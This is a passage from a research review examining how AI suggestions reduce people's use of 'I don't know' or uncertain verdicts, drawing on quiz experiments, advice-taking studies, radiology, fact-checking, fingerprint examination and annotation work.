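In a later study, half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. But the same treatment raised accuracy more on puzzles without a chatbot (from 42% to 64%) than on puzzles with a faulty one (from 31% to 46%). The drop in accuracy from having a faulty chatbot therefore grew from about 12 points to 19. Because participants received the incentives and the feedback together, the study can't separate their effects.

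Shaw and Nave did not measure abstention, and their puzzles would have been an awkward test of it, because people rarely feel that they don't know when a wrong answer is tempting. Participants without AI were considerably more confident than accurate, like the students who were sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A chatbot that repeats the tempting answer removes a chance to think again, but perhaps few participants would have abstained without it.

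Doctors also changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing wrong AI advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) asked 50 general practitioners to assess ten skin lesions, first alone and then with the diagnosis of a fictitious AI. On the two lesions the AI got wrong, correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22%. The doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points, but the rise was not statistically significant, so the pilot does not establish that wrong advice made them more confident.

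This contrasts with the film experiments, where confidence more than doubled. Following advice while still in doubt looks more like a lower standard for answering than a stronger belief in the answer, but two lesions are too few to be sure. The doctors could also refer a patient to a specialist, which is a form of escalation. The share of management plans that were correct fell from 54% to 25% when the AI was wrong. However, the AI had called one cancer benign and one benign lesion cancer, so we can't tell from the combined figure whether doctors referred fewer patients or just the wrong ones.

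### People who ignore the aid

Not everyone follows automated advice. *Humans and Automation*, by Parasuraman and Riley, distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it) and stressed how widely individuals differ. In Shaw and Nave's second study, 170 of 485 people used the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy did not depend on whether it was right. In the aircraft scenario, Skitka found that one cluster of students tended to favour the computer and another tended to favour the gauges.

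Trust in AI predicts some of this variation. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. A dislike of ambiguity, called "need for cognitive closure", may also matter, which would be relevant to abstention. In their first study, people with a stronger need for closure were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answer once they had asked for it. Skitka found correlations of about 0.26 between similar traits and following the computer, but a different trait correlated in each scenario and she tested many traits, so the correlations could be due to chance.

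Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because people can have several reasons for missing what an aid fails to flag, and a remedy such as training addresses only some of them. The objection also applies to abstention. A rater who gives the AI's answer instead of "I don't know" may trust the AI, be tired, or not have looked at the item closely enough to have a doubt.

### Predictions for abstention

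If the main problem is that people stop looking, abstention should fall most when checking takes effort and the contrary evidence is out of sight. This roughly describes a rater who must search the web to verify a claim. A rater comparing two short replies has the evidence on the screen, as in Skitka's scenarios, and should be less affected. Time pressure may matter less than expected. A 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's second study lowered accuracy but did not make people follow faulty advice more often.

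Omission errors suggest that people may also abstain less when the AI makes no suggestion, which the film experiments could not detect because their AI always gave an answer. When an AI highlights possible errors in a document, a rater may assume that an unmarked passage has been checked and approve it, when a rater working alone would have answered "can't assess". A study that counted only accepted suggestions would miss this lost abstention, because the AI made no suggestion about the passage.

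No one has measured the size of either effect, because doing so requires a task that lets people decline to answer and a record of who declined. Some professions with a formal "uncertain" verdict keep such records, as do some annotation projects that let people skip items.

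## When should advice turn "I don't know" into an answer?

Advice should turn "I don't know" into an answer when it raises the person's chance of being correct above the answering threshold. Adopting an AI's suggestion may therefore be a mistake or a reasonable bet, depending on what the person knows about the AI. Psychologists have mostly found that people give advice too little weight, but the film experiments seem to show people giving it too much.

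### How far advice moves people

In the standard experiment, a participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used this design to study both how much advice influences people and how much it helps them. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

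Suppose you guess that two cities are 400 km apart, an adviser says 700 km, and you settle on 490 km. You moved 90 km of the 300 km toward the adviser's estimate, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means you ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means you adopted it fully.

A weight of 0.5 is often best when neither person is known to be more accurate, because their errors partly cancel. If the true distance is 580 km, the average of the two estimates (550 km) is off by 30 km, while your compromise of 490 km is off by 90 km.

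Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal for the usual finding that people move only about a third of the way to the adviser's answer. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that people moved 39% of the way on average. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true figure may be lower. People moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The main analysis did not include the advice's actual accuracy because too few studies reported it.

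Psychologists call this tendency egocentric discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two possible causes: people stay too close to their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

People might respond differently to advice from a machine. "Algorithm appreciation" means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for avoiding an algorithm even when it does better than people, after finding that people lost faith in an algorithm once they saw it make mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues don't mention giving participants feedback after each question, so the film participants probably had little chance to see their AI make mistakes.

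Recent work does not suggest that people generally defer to machines. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people made visual judgments with advice from seven artificial advisers of varying skill and confidence. The advice helped, but people gave too much weight to their own judgment. According to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), they did so even when told how good they and the adviser were, and they missed the most benefit when the adviser was best. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a preference for AI, but neither kind of advice changed what people did when money depended on it.

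People's beliefs about an adviser's accuracy may matter more than whether the adviser is a machine. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* provides some support for this, with experiments that included advice from another participant and from a computer algorithm.

### No estimate to defend

People normally discount advice, yet in the film experiments they almost stopped abstaining. One explanation is that someone who would have said "I don't know" has no estimate of their own to defend.

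Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel came close to testing this in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (2011). They asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. Half the students knew what each food was, gave an estimate and then saw five estimates from other people. The rest saw a letter in place of each food's name, along with six estimates from people who had known what the food was.

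Students who knew the food kept their first estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time. The "blindfolded" students had no estimate to keep and gave the six opinions roughly equal weight. Their average error was 66 calories, compared with 76 for the students who knew the food. In a second study, nobody had to state a first estimate, but students who knew the food still did worse, presumably because they had formed an estimate in their heads.

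This supports the explanation, as do the experiments in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018). People in those experiments discounted advice less on difficult tasks, where they were less confident. The film questions were difficult, and people without AI were only about 30% confident in their answers.

But the explanation doesn't account for the participants' confidence. The blindfolded students were less confident than the others (47% compared with 56%), although they were more accurate. In the film experiment that measured confidence, access to AI more than doubled it. One difference is that the students saw conflicting opinions, with estimates for an orange ranging from 50 to 320 calories, while the film participants saw a single answer. Marcoccia and colleagues make a similar point about search engines, which may return conflicting sources and so give people a reason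 to pause.

The contrast with earlier research is also smaller than it looks, because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. The weight of advice can't be calculated for someone who has no first estimate. It also makes little sense for answers that aren't numbers, such as "cat" and "falcon", because there is no scale between them. Bailey and colleagues left such choices out.

When people have to pick one answer, they can discount advice heavily and still copy it every time. For example, a participant might think their own guess has a 15% chance of being right. The AI's record would justify 80% confidence in its answer, but the participant discounts this to 60%. Even at 60%, the AI's answer is much more likely to be right than the participant's guess, and it is worth giving if a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses.

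The correct answers that people lost are harder to explain, since earlier research suggests that people should have defended them. Marcoccia and colleagues add that advice conflicting with a person's tentative answer should normally make them less confident and more inclined to abstain. This objection is fair for people who remembered the film, but weaker for those who would have scored a point by guessing that a turtle was green.

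### Two meanings of "sensible"

In the groups with money at stake, a right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, so anyone who thought the AI was more than 50% likely to be right should have answered. In the groups without stakes, a wrong answer had no penalty, so even a small chance of being right could justify a guess.

Marcoccia and colleagues report nothing to suggest that participants knew the AI was nearly always wrong. Participants' average confidence in Study 2 was about 75%, which fits a belief that the AI was right three times in four. If so, they had good reason to answer. When money was at stake, a participant who was 75% sure would expect to gain 5 cents per question by answering.

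This is an inference, because the researchers did not report asking participants how often they thought the AI was right. The ratings also came after people had answered, and many people may have been much less sure than the average. But the belief would not have been absurd. When the researchers later gave ChatGPT-5.5 the same six questions, it got five right by the researchers' own marking.

Marcoccia and colleagues reject this defence, arguing that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in abstention "cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool". They judge the decision by how reliable the tool was, but the defence depends on what the participants had reason to believe. A patient who takes the wrong pill because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle has relied on an unreliable label, but has not acted foolishly.

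The experiments rule out the possibility that people deferred to an AI that was in fact reliable, but people may still have reasonably expected it to be. Testing that would require measuring or changing their expectations. The damage to whoever uses the labels is the same whether or not those expectations were reasonable.

One result counts against the simplest version of the defence. Participants with money at stake asked for the AI's answer less often than the others, 4.9 times out of six compared with 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 compared with 5.3 in Study 3. Asking was free, so someone who thought the AI was right three times in four should have asked at least as often when accuracy paid. Some participants probably had doubts about the AI that they acted on only when money was at stake.

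### What the answers cost

The payment rule makes it possible to put a price on the lost abstentions. These are the results for the groups in Study 3 with stakes, with the wrong answers and payoffs calculated from the published averages:

| Response | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right (gain 10 cents) | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| Wrong (lose 10 cents) | 32.4% | 76.2% |
| Abstained (no change) | 40.7% | 7.8% |
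| Average payoff per question | −0.5 cents | −6.0 cents |

Over six questions, people without AI lost about 3 cents and people with AI lost about 36. Losses were similar in Studies 2 and 4, at about 1.2 and 0.7 cents per question without AI and 6.4 cents with AI in both studies.

On net, about 3.3 cents of the extra 5.5-cent loss in Study 3 came from abstentions that became wrong answers. The other 2.2 cents came from right answers that became wrong ones. There were fewer of these, but each cost 20 cents because the participant lost the reward and paid the penalty.

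Both groups would have done better by leaving every question blank. People without AI were closer to the right level of abstention than people with AI, but they still answered slightly too often, since only 45% of the answers they gave were right.

The AI would not have had to be very accurate to change this conclusion. If people with AI had answered as often as they did but got 47% of those answers right, they would have lost no more money than people without it. Above 50%, they would have made money.

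### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misjudge how much an AI's agreement adds to what they already know. Suppose a radiologist initially thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia. A shadow on the X-ray then raises that estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. An AI analyses the same X-ray and also reports 80%.

If the AI used completely separate evidence, the radiologist can multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if it only detected the same shadow, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. In that case, a radiologist who needs to be 90% sure before giving a verdict should still abstain, but counting the shadow twice would lead them to answer.

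Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found signs of this error among 227 radiologists. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared these assessments with the average opinion of five specialists.

The AI did better than 78% of the radiologists, but access to its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. Access helped when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. When the AI put the probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

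To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combined the two sources:

log-odds of final estimate = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds of own estimate

Log-odds are useful here because independent pieces of evidence add up. An ideal radiologist would have b = d = 1 and count only what the AI added to their own reading. In the best-fitting version, radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. So they counted some evidence twice but also gave the AI much too little weight.

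These errors can offset each other. With those weights, the radiologist in the pneumonia example would end up about 83% sure, close to the correct 80%. Someone who trusted the AI as much as their own judgment would end up 94% sure. Double counting therefore threatens abstention most among people who trust the AI and have also looked at the evidence themselves.

This could easily happen in rating work, where a person and an AI may read the same two essays or rely on the same web page. It probably mattered less in the film experiments, since most participants had little evidence of their own to count twice.

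### Fact-checkers who trusted the AI too little

A large fact-checking experiment found no general tendency to give in to AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database built from Wikipedia. Participants saw each statement with an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true, and told participants so.

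People got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by always following the AI. They did better than the AI when it was unsure, getting 62% right on statements it rated at 50%. But when the AI rated a statement below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Moehring says in Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that participants sometimes overrode the AI even when it was 95% sure.

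The main cause was participants' overconfidence in their own evidence. Of the statements they marked as definitely false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, weighed their own readings about right but gave too little weight to the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

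People can be overconfident in their own evidence only if they have some. The fact-checkers had a link to a Google search and reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements, while many film participants had only a vague memory or none. This may be why the fact-checkers followed the AI too little and the film participants followed it too much. But the fact-checkers also saw a probability instead of a confident sentence and learned after each statement whether they had been right, which could also explain the difference.

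Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI put the probability that it was true at 100% rather than 50%. This only slightly affected the quality of their own evidence, and spending less time on easy cases can be sensible.

Neither experiment by Agarwal and his co-authors lets us measure abstention. Fact-checkers answered on a slider from 0 to 100%, and the researchers counted anything up to 50% as a verdict of "false". If someone had no idea and left the slider in the middle, that also counted as "false".

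Still, the fact-checking experiment shows that someone who can't tell needs to know how likely the AI's answer is to be correct. If the rater has no useful evidence and the AI's probabilities are accurate, the rater should adopt its answer only when the probability exceeds the answering threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the rater should accept an answer the AI rates 80% likely to be correct, but abstain if the AI's rating is 69%. When the AI only suggests an answer, as in the film experiments, the rater has to guess the probability.

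Deferring to AI becomes more attractive as AI improves. By 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access got 86.4% of a sample of these statements right, and Agarwal and colleagues predicted that people who saw its ratings would get 83.0% right. On such a task, deferring too little may be worse than deferring too much.

### Why doubt might disappear

A reasonable belief in the AI's accuracy could explain much of the fall in abstention, but there are at least four other candidates.

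A fluent answer may feel true and so end the search for doubts too early. Marcoccia and colleagues favour this explanation, which fits the increase in confidence. But fluency may also give people a reason to think that the AI knows the answer, and the confidence ratings alone can't distinguish that belief from the effect of fluency itself.

Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. Someone who has just read an AI's answer may likewise feel they knew it all along. This would also raise their confidence, and the effect might last after they stop using the AI.

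A rater may be more willing to risk an error if they can partly blame the tool that suggested it, but this alone can't explain the jump in confidence. The motive also seems unlikely in an anonymous online survey about films, though it's more plausible in a job where a supervisor reviews mistakes.

Saving effort is a poor explanation for the lost abstentions, because leaving a question blank is easier than copying a suggestion. In most of the film experiments, people even had to ask for the suggestion first. Effort would matter more in a job where skipping a question requires a written reason. It could also explain why people copied answers they might have worked out themselves, since copying is easier than thinking.

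One experiment could separate these explanations fairly well. Participants would get difficult questions, each with a suggested answer that is right half the time, and could skip any of them. The researchers would randomly vary whether participants know how often the suggestions are right, whether the suggestion is a fluent paragraph or a bare answer, whether the participant alone is penalized for errors, and whether copying the suggestion takes one click or requires retyping. Before deciding whether to answer, participants would rate the chance that the suggestion is right, so the researchers would have ratings even for skipped questions. Finally, participants would predict their score on new questions without AI.

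| Explanation | What should bring abstention back | What the ratings should show |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the AI is accurate | Learning its success rate | Ratings fall to about 50% |
| Fluency | Bare answers | Higher ratings for fluent paragraphs, even when people know the success rate |
| Mistaking its knowledge for your own | Possibly nothing in the set-up | People expect to do too well without AI |
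| Shared blame | Making the participant pay for every error | Little change, but people answer at lower ratings |
| Saved effort | Requiring people to retype the suggestion | Little change |

The penalty for a wrong answer should be larger than the reward for a right one. If they were equal, a participant who correctly believed the suggestion had a 50% chance of being right would have no reason to prefer either answering or abstaining. If the penalty were three times the reward, a participant with no other evidence should abstain, and one who knew the success rate but answered anyway would be making a mistake in both senses.

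The ratings could also change the result, as the confidence scale may have done in Study 2. One group should therefore do the task without ratings, so the researchers can check whether asking about doubt changes how often people act on it.

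## Do professionals with a formal "uncertain" verdict use it less with AI?

Professionals who have a formal "uncertain" verdict seem to use it slightly less often with AI, though some use it more. Three studies counted how often mammogram readers chose the category for "probably benign, check again soon". Its share of all readings was 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points lower with AI. In the film experiments, abstention fell by 16 to 41 points.

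These professions are a good test because declining to decide is a recognised part of the job. A fingerprint examiner who reports "inconclusive" has chosen that verdict deliberately, whereas a blank in the film experiments could mean doubt or carelessness. The test is imperfect, though, because professionals' "uncertain" verdicts rarely mean just "I don't know".

### What the categories mean

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with prints from known people, and can abstain at two points. The examiner can first decide that the mark has "no value" because it is too poor to compare. Otherwise the examiner compares the prints and reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. "Inconclusive" is close to pure abstention, since it leaves open who made the mark.

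An inconclusive verdict can also be a way to avoid a risky decision. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024) describes a proposal to withdraw the option when a print contains enough information for a definite conclusion, so that examiners have no "easy way out".

Mammogram readers use a scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). Categories 1 and 2 mean the reader sees nothing worrying, while 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy. Category 0 means the mammogram is inconclusive and the woman needs other tests, so a reader who chooses it is abstaining and escalating the case.

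It is harder to say whether category 3, "probably benign", counts as an "uncertain" verdict. *Evaluation of AI diagnostic systems for breast ultrasound* (2025) notes that BI-RADS recommends a biopsy once the chance of cancer reaches 2%. A radiologist who chooses category 3 should therefore be more than 98% sure that the finding is harmless, which seems closer to a verdict of "benign" than to an "uncertain" one.

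But the answering threshold depends on the stakes. If missing a cancer is a hundred times as bad as correctly reassuring a healthy woman is good, a radiologist should be at least 100/101, or about 99%, sure that a woman is healthy before reassuring her. A radiologist who is 98.5% sure should then wait for more evidence. Category 3 leads to close monitoring, so a radiologist can use it to give a likely diagnosis while abstaining on what to do.

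To calculate accuracy, researchers have to count category 3 as either positive or negative, and they disagree about which. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) counted it as positive, while *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* (Ramli Hamid, Ab Mumin and colleagues, 2025) counted it as benign. Showing what happened to uncertain verdicts therefore requires the counts for each category, not just the usual accuracy figures.

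### Where the match sits in the list

Fingerprint examiners worked with machine suggestions long before chatbots existed. An automated fingerprint identification system extracts features from a mark, such as the points where ridges end or divide, and searches a database for similar prints. It returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches. The ranking serves as a suggestion about which candidate is most likely to match.

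Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether that order influences examiners. They slipped 3,680 candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, with 15 comparisons per list and 55,200 in total. In the lists that contained the matching print, they placed it first, close to first, close to last or last.

The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it and how often they wrongly called it inconclusive. When examiners identified the wrong person, they tended to pick someone near the top of the list, even if the true match was further down. Position mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison. The system's similarity score for the match made no difference.

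*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) also reports that the examiners spent more time on whichever print came first. Less attention to later prints could therefore explain some of the false inconclusives. An examiner who expects the answer at the top may glance at the twelfth candidate, see some resemblance, and neither pursue it nor rule it out.

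This is the reverse of the film experiments, because the machine's output seems to have led examiners to abstain on some questions they could have answered. However, every examiner worked from a ranked list, so the experiment can't show whether ranking raised the total number of inconclusive verdicts or only moved them to different candidates.

Examiners would sometimes be right to abstain more often after a machine search. Suppose a smudged mark has so little detail that one in a million unrelated fingers would closely resemble it. If the police already have a suspect, that person's finger is very unlikely to resemble the mark by chance. But a search of ten million fingers should turn up about ten lookalikes, and the system will put them near the top of the list. The same degree of similarity is then much weaker evidence, so an examiner who would have identified the suspect in the first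 case should report "inconclusive" in the second.

Dror and Wertheim point out that examiners had no guidelines on how to adjust their decision threshold when using such a system. Gibb and Riemen (2023) observe in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* that the problem grows with the size of the database. In the Dutch police procedure they describe, some disputed marks go to a panel of three further examiners. If the panel can't agree either, the verdict is the most cautious opinion, "inconclusive".

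In a more recent test, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) used prints found by the FBI's search system. Each of 156 examiners received 100 pairs to evaluate, according to To and Cuellar (2026) in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. We can't use this test to learn whether the machine changes how often examiners abstain, because all the known prints came from machine searches and it has no comparison group without them.

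Examiners also change their verdicts to or from "inconclusive" without any new suggestion. Ulery and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, had examiners judge pairs of prints a second time, under conditions designed to minimise bias. When examiners changed their decision, the new one was usually "inconclusive". Researchers who compare a first reading without AI and a second reading with it may therefore mistake ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the AI.

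### Doubtful mammograms in Sweden

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) ran this kind of before-and-after study in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. They used 758 mammograms, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years and half from women who stayed healthy. Two radiologists shared the role of first reader, and a third was the second reader. The radiologists flagged suspicious exams and rated each exam from 1 to 5 on a scale like BI-RADS. At least six weeks later, they read the mammograms again with the AI's scores and its marks on the images.

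Nearly all the flags the readers withdrew were on exams they had rated 3. The first reader withdrew 30% of the flags on those exams (64 of 215) and 2% of the flags on exams rated 4 or 5 (2 of 106). For the second reader, the figures were 48% (97 of 201) and 10% (5 of 50). Good advice should have this effect, since new information should matter most to people who are close to undecided.

Most of the changes were also correct. The woman was healthy in 61% of the category 3 cases that the first reader cleared and in 70% of those the second reader cleared. Together, the readers withdrew 107 false alarms and 54 correct warnings. With this mix of patients, the changes are an improvement only if missing a cancer is less than about twice as bad as flagging a healthy woman.

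Cancer is far rarer in ordinary screening, where Dang and colleagues put the natural rate at 7 or 8 per thousand women. If radiologists withdrew flags from the same proportions of healthy women and women with cancer as in the study, they would clear about 260 healthy women for every woman with cancer. The real figure would probably be lower, because radiologists flag far fewer healthy women in ordinary screening and so have fewer false alarms to withdraw. Still, the example shows why losing an uncertain verdict can be a gain or a serious loss, depending on the setting.

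Whether readers were right to withdraw a flag also varied with the type of finding. Across all withdrawn flags, they were right in 30 of 34 cases where they had noted an asymmetry between the breasts, but in only 5 of 17 where they had noted calcifications. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the AI helped readers resolve some doubts but also led them to dismiss others wrongly.

The AI's settings probably determined the direction of the changes. It gives each exam a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers used a cut-off that matched radiologists in ordinary screening. It flagged 36% of the exams in this set, while 59% were flagged by at least one unassisted radiologist. With AI, the radiologists withdrew 168 flags and added 6. A lower cut-off might have led them to flag more of the exams they were unsure about.

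Readers didn't read the exams a second time without AI, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, but inconsistency alone should have produced more changes in the other direction. The study counted withdrawn flags instead of comparing how many exams readers rated 3 in each session, so it can't show how far use of the category fell.

### Counting category 3

Three other studies did publish those counts. The third, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), involved ten radiology residents in Romania. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

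| Study | Readers | Readings in each condition | Category 3 without AI | Category 3 with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | 12 radiologists | 7,536 | 993 (13.2%) | 967 (12.8%) |
| Ramli Hamid and colleagues | 2 radiologists, 2 trainees | 1,736 | 147 (8.5%) | 124 (7.1%) |
| Cîrlig and colleagues | 10 residents | 2,230 | 386 (17.3%) | 367 (16.5%) |

All three totals fell slightly, and their sum fell about 4%, from 1,526 to 1,458. The readings come from only 26 people, so a few individuals' habits could explain a difference of this size.

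Dang and colleagues had the best design for this purpose. Each radiologist read half the mammograms with AI in the first session and the other half with AI in the second, so the effects of practice should roughly cancel out. Use of category 3 hardly changed, and the improvement was in the definite verdicts. On 397 occasions without AI and 326 with it, a radiologist wrongly put a breast in category 1 or 2 when an expert had placed it in category 4 or 5.

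In one example, the AI gave a woman's cancer a score of 6 out of 10, which meant "indeterminate". Without AI, seven of the twelve radiologists saw nothing suspicious, two chose category 3 and three suspected cancer. With AI, the counts were one, two and nine, so a net six had moved from one definite verdict to the other. This shift was in the right direction, but these radiologists seem to have treated "indeterminate" as a warning.

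In the Malaysian study by Ramli Hamid and colleagues, use of category 3, the uncertain verdict, changed little overall with AI but a lot for individual readers. The two qualified radiologists went from 36 uses to 16 and from 28 to 8. One trainee went from 73 to 58, but the other went from 10 to 42. The experienced readers' use fell by more than half, while the trainees' combined use rose. With only two people in each group, this is weak evidence about the effect of experience in general. The session with AI also always came second, six weeks after the first.

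The Romanian residents saw their own earlier rating and confidence score next to the AI's output, then decided whether to change either. This probably made them more likely to keep their first answer, as people in advice experiments do when they have already committed to an estimate. They changed the category in only 9.7% of readings.

Even so, the loss of 19 category 3 ratings is a net figure. Residents raised 78 ratings from below 3 to 3 or higher and lowered 33 from above 3 to 3 or lower, so as many as 111 ratings may have entered the category. By the same reasoning, as many as 130 may have left it. Both numbers are lower if some ratings skipped category 3, but the difference is 19 either way. AI may therefore change which cases people are unsure about while barely changing how many there are.

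The residents' confidence changed much more than their use of category 3. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the number of readings rated 3 or lower fell 37%, from 668 to 418. In 325 readings they changed only their confidence, and in 271 of those they said it was because they trusted the AI over their own first judgment. Their agreement with an expert panel on the exact category rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%.

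This looks more like the film experiments, where confidence rose sharply but accuracy did not. A hospital that recorded only the category would have missed most of the change. However, residents may also feel surer when they see a case a second time, and the study had no group that reread the images without AI.

### When the mammogram isn't enough

Category 0 would be a better test than category 3, because it is closer in meaning to "I can't tell from this", but researchers tend to remove it. Dang and colleagues required a rating from 1 to 5, and the residents had the same five options.

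*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening* (2022) reports a Chinese study in which radiologists could choose category 0. They did so twice in 564 readings without AI and twice in 562 with AI. The study therefore found no difference, but with so few cases it could have revealed only a huge increase. The researchers then excluded all four cases from the analysis because they could not score them as right or wrong.

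In *Mammography-based artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection, diagnosis, and BI-RADS categorization* (2025), radiologists used AI to reassess 407 breasts originally put in category 0, replacing these abstentions with verdicts. They found cancer in only 7 of the 43 breasts that had it, but correctly cleared 352 of the 364 healthy ones.

The new verdicts were right 88% of the time, slightly less often than if every breast had been called healthy (89%). The same AI, working alone, found 83% of cancers in a separate set of images. The original readers had good reason to abstain, since even a capable AI was little help in these cases and the women needed other tests.

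Carragher and Hancock (2022) note that automated face-matching gates at airports still need a human operator to watch for errors and inconclusive results. The machine abstains by passing a case to the operator, so a fair count would also have to record whether the operator can decline to decide. Thyroid biopsies are more like mammograms, because the standard reporting system has a category for cells of undetermined significance. Counting how often specialists choose that category with and without AI would be another useful test.

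### Experts and film viewers

Radiologists kept most of their uncertain verdicts even though their AI was much better than the film participants' AI. The Swedish system was right about 82% of the mammograms on its own, while the film AI was right at most one time in nine. If people stopped abstaining only because they expected the AI to be right, radiologists should have stopped more readily than the film participants, unless those participants greatly overestimated their AI.

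One likely reason is that radiologists, like the fact-checkers, had their own evidence, and the AI gave them a score or level of suspicion instead of a fluent sentence. They can look at the shadow the AI has marked and still find it ambiguous. Category 3 also comes with a plan for the patient, which makes it a more useful answer than leaving a film question blank.

Skill may matter as well. Langenburg (2009) asked fingerprint specialists to check comparisons and showed some of them conclusions that they believed came from an internationally recognised expert. Those specialists gave fewer definite conclusions than the others. Novices in a similar test were more easily led into errors. The suggestions were attributed to a person, not a machine, but the results show that a suggestion can make a professional more cautious. Perhaps the specialists doubted the suggested answer but were reluctant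 to contradict it, so they chose "inconclusive".

The effect of the stakes is harder to judge. Radiologists learn their habits in clinics, where missing a cancer is far worse than losing 10 cents. But no patient's treatment depended on these mammography studies, and Dang and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists perform better in the clinic than in the laboratory. Only the fingerprint lists were part of real casework, and the machine's ranking still affected when those examiners abstained.

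## What happens to labels when annotators start from an AI suggestion?

When annotators start from an AI suggestion, their labels move towards the AI's and they usually agree with one another more. They probably also abstain less, but a search found no annotation studies that count "unsure" labels with and without suggestions. The evidence is therefore indirect and covers how much work it takes to doubt a suggestion, how many of the AI's mistakes annotators catch, and how much of their disagreement remains.

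### One click to accept

Pre-annotation makes accepting the AI's answer the easiest choice, because the answer is already filled in. In the film experiments, by contrast, leaving a question blank was easier than copying the AI's answer.

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, built a system for labelling medical notes and tested it on 18 clinicians. The task is to find each medical term and link it to one of more than 400,000 concepts. For a term with no pre-annotation, the clinician works through these steps:

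1. Highlight the term, for example "carbo".
2. Look through ten recommended concepts.
3. If none of them fits, search the vocabulary for "carboplatin".
4. Select a concept, or indicate that there is no matching concept or only an ambiguous match.

A pre-annotation already outlines the term and assigns it a concept. To accept it, the clinician clicks on the term and then on a green tick. A clinician who doubts the suggestion has to work out what is wrong and then look for something better. When the suggestion was right, clinicians took a median of 5 seconds, compared with 7 for those starting from scratch. When its label was wrong, they took about 5 seconds longer than those starting from scratch.

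This extra work can lower the confidence an annotator needs before answering, as any other penalty for abstaining can. Suppose a right label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and an abstention scores 0. The annotator should then answer only when more than 75% sure, but if abstaining takes effort they value at 0.4 points, the threshold drops to 65%. An annotator who is 70% sure should now accept the suggestion, even though they know no more than before. The people who use the labels don't do the extra work, so they would still prefer an abstention.

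The clinicians checked most suggestions. They accepted more than 99% of those that were entirely correct, while the median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong labels. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten clinicians accepted the concept "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. One clinician accepted 58% of the wrong labels despite having been more accurate than average in an earlier round without pre-annotations.

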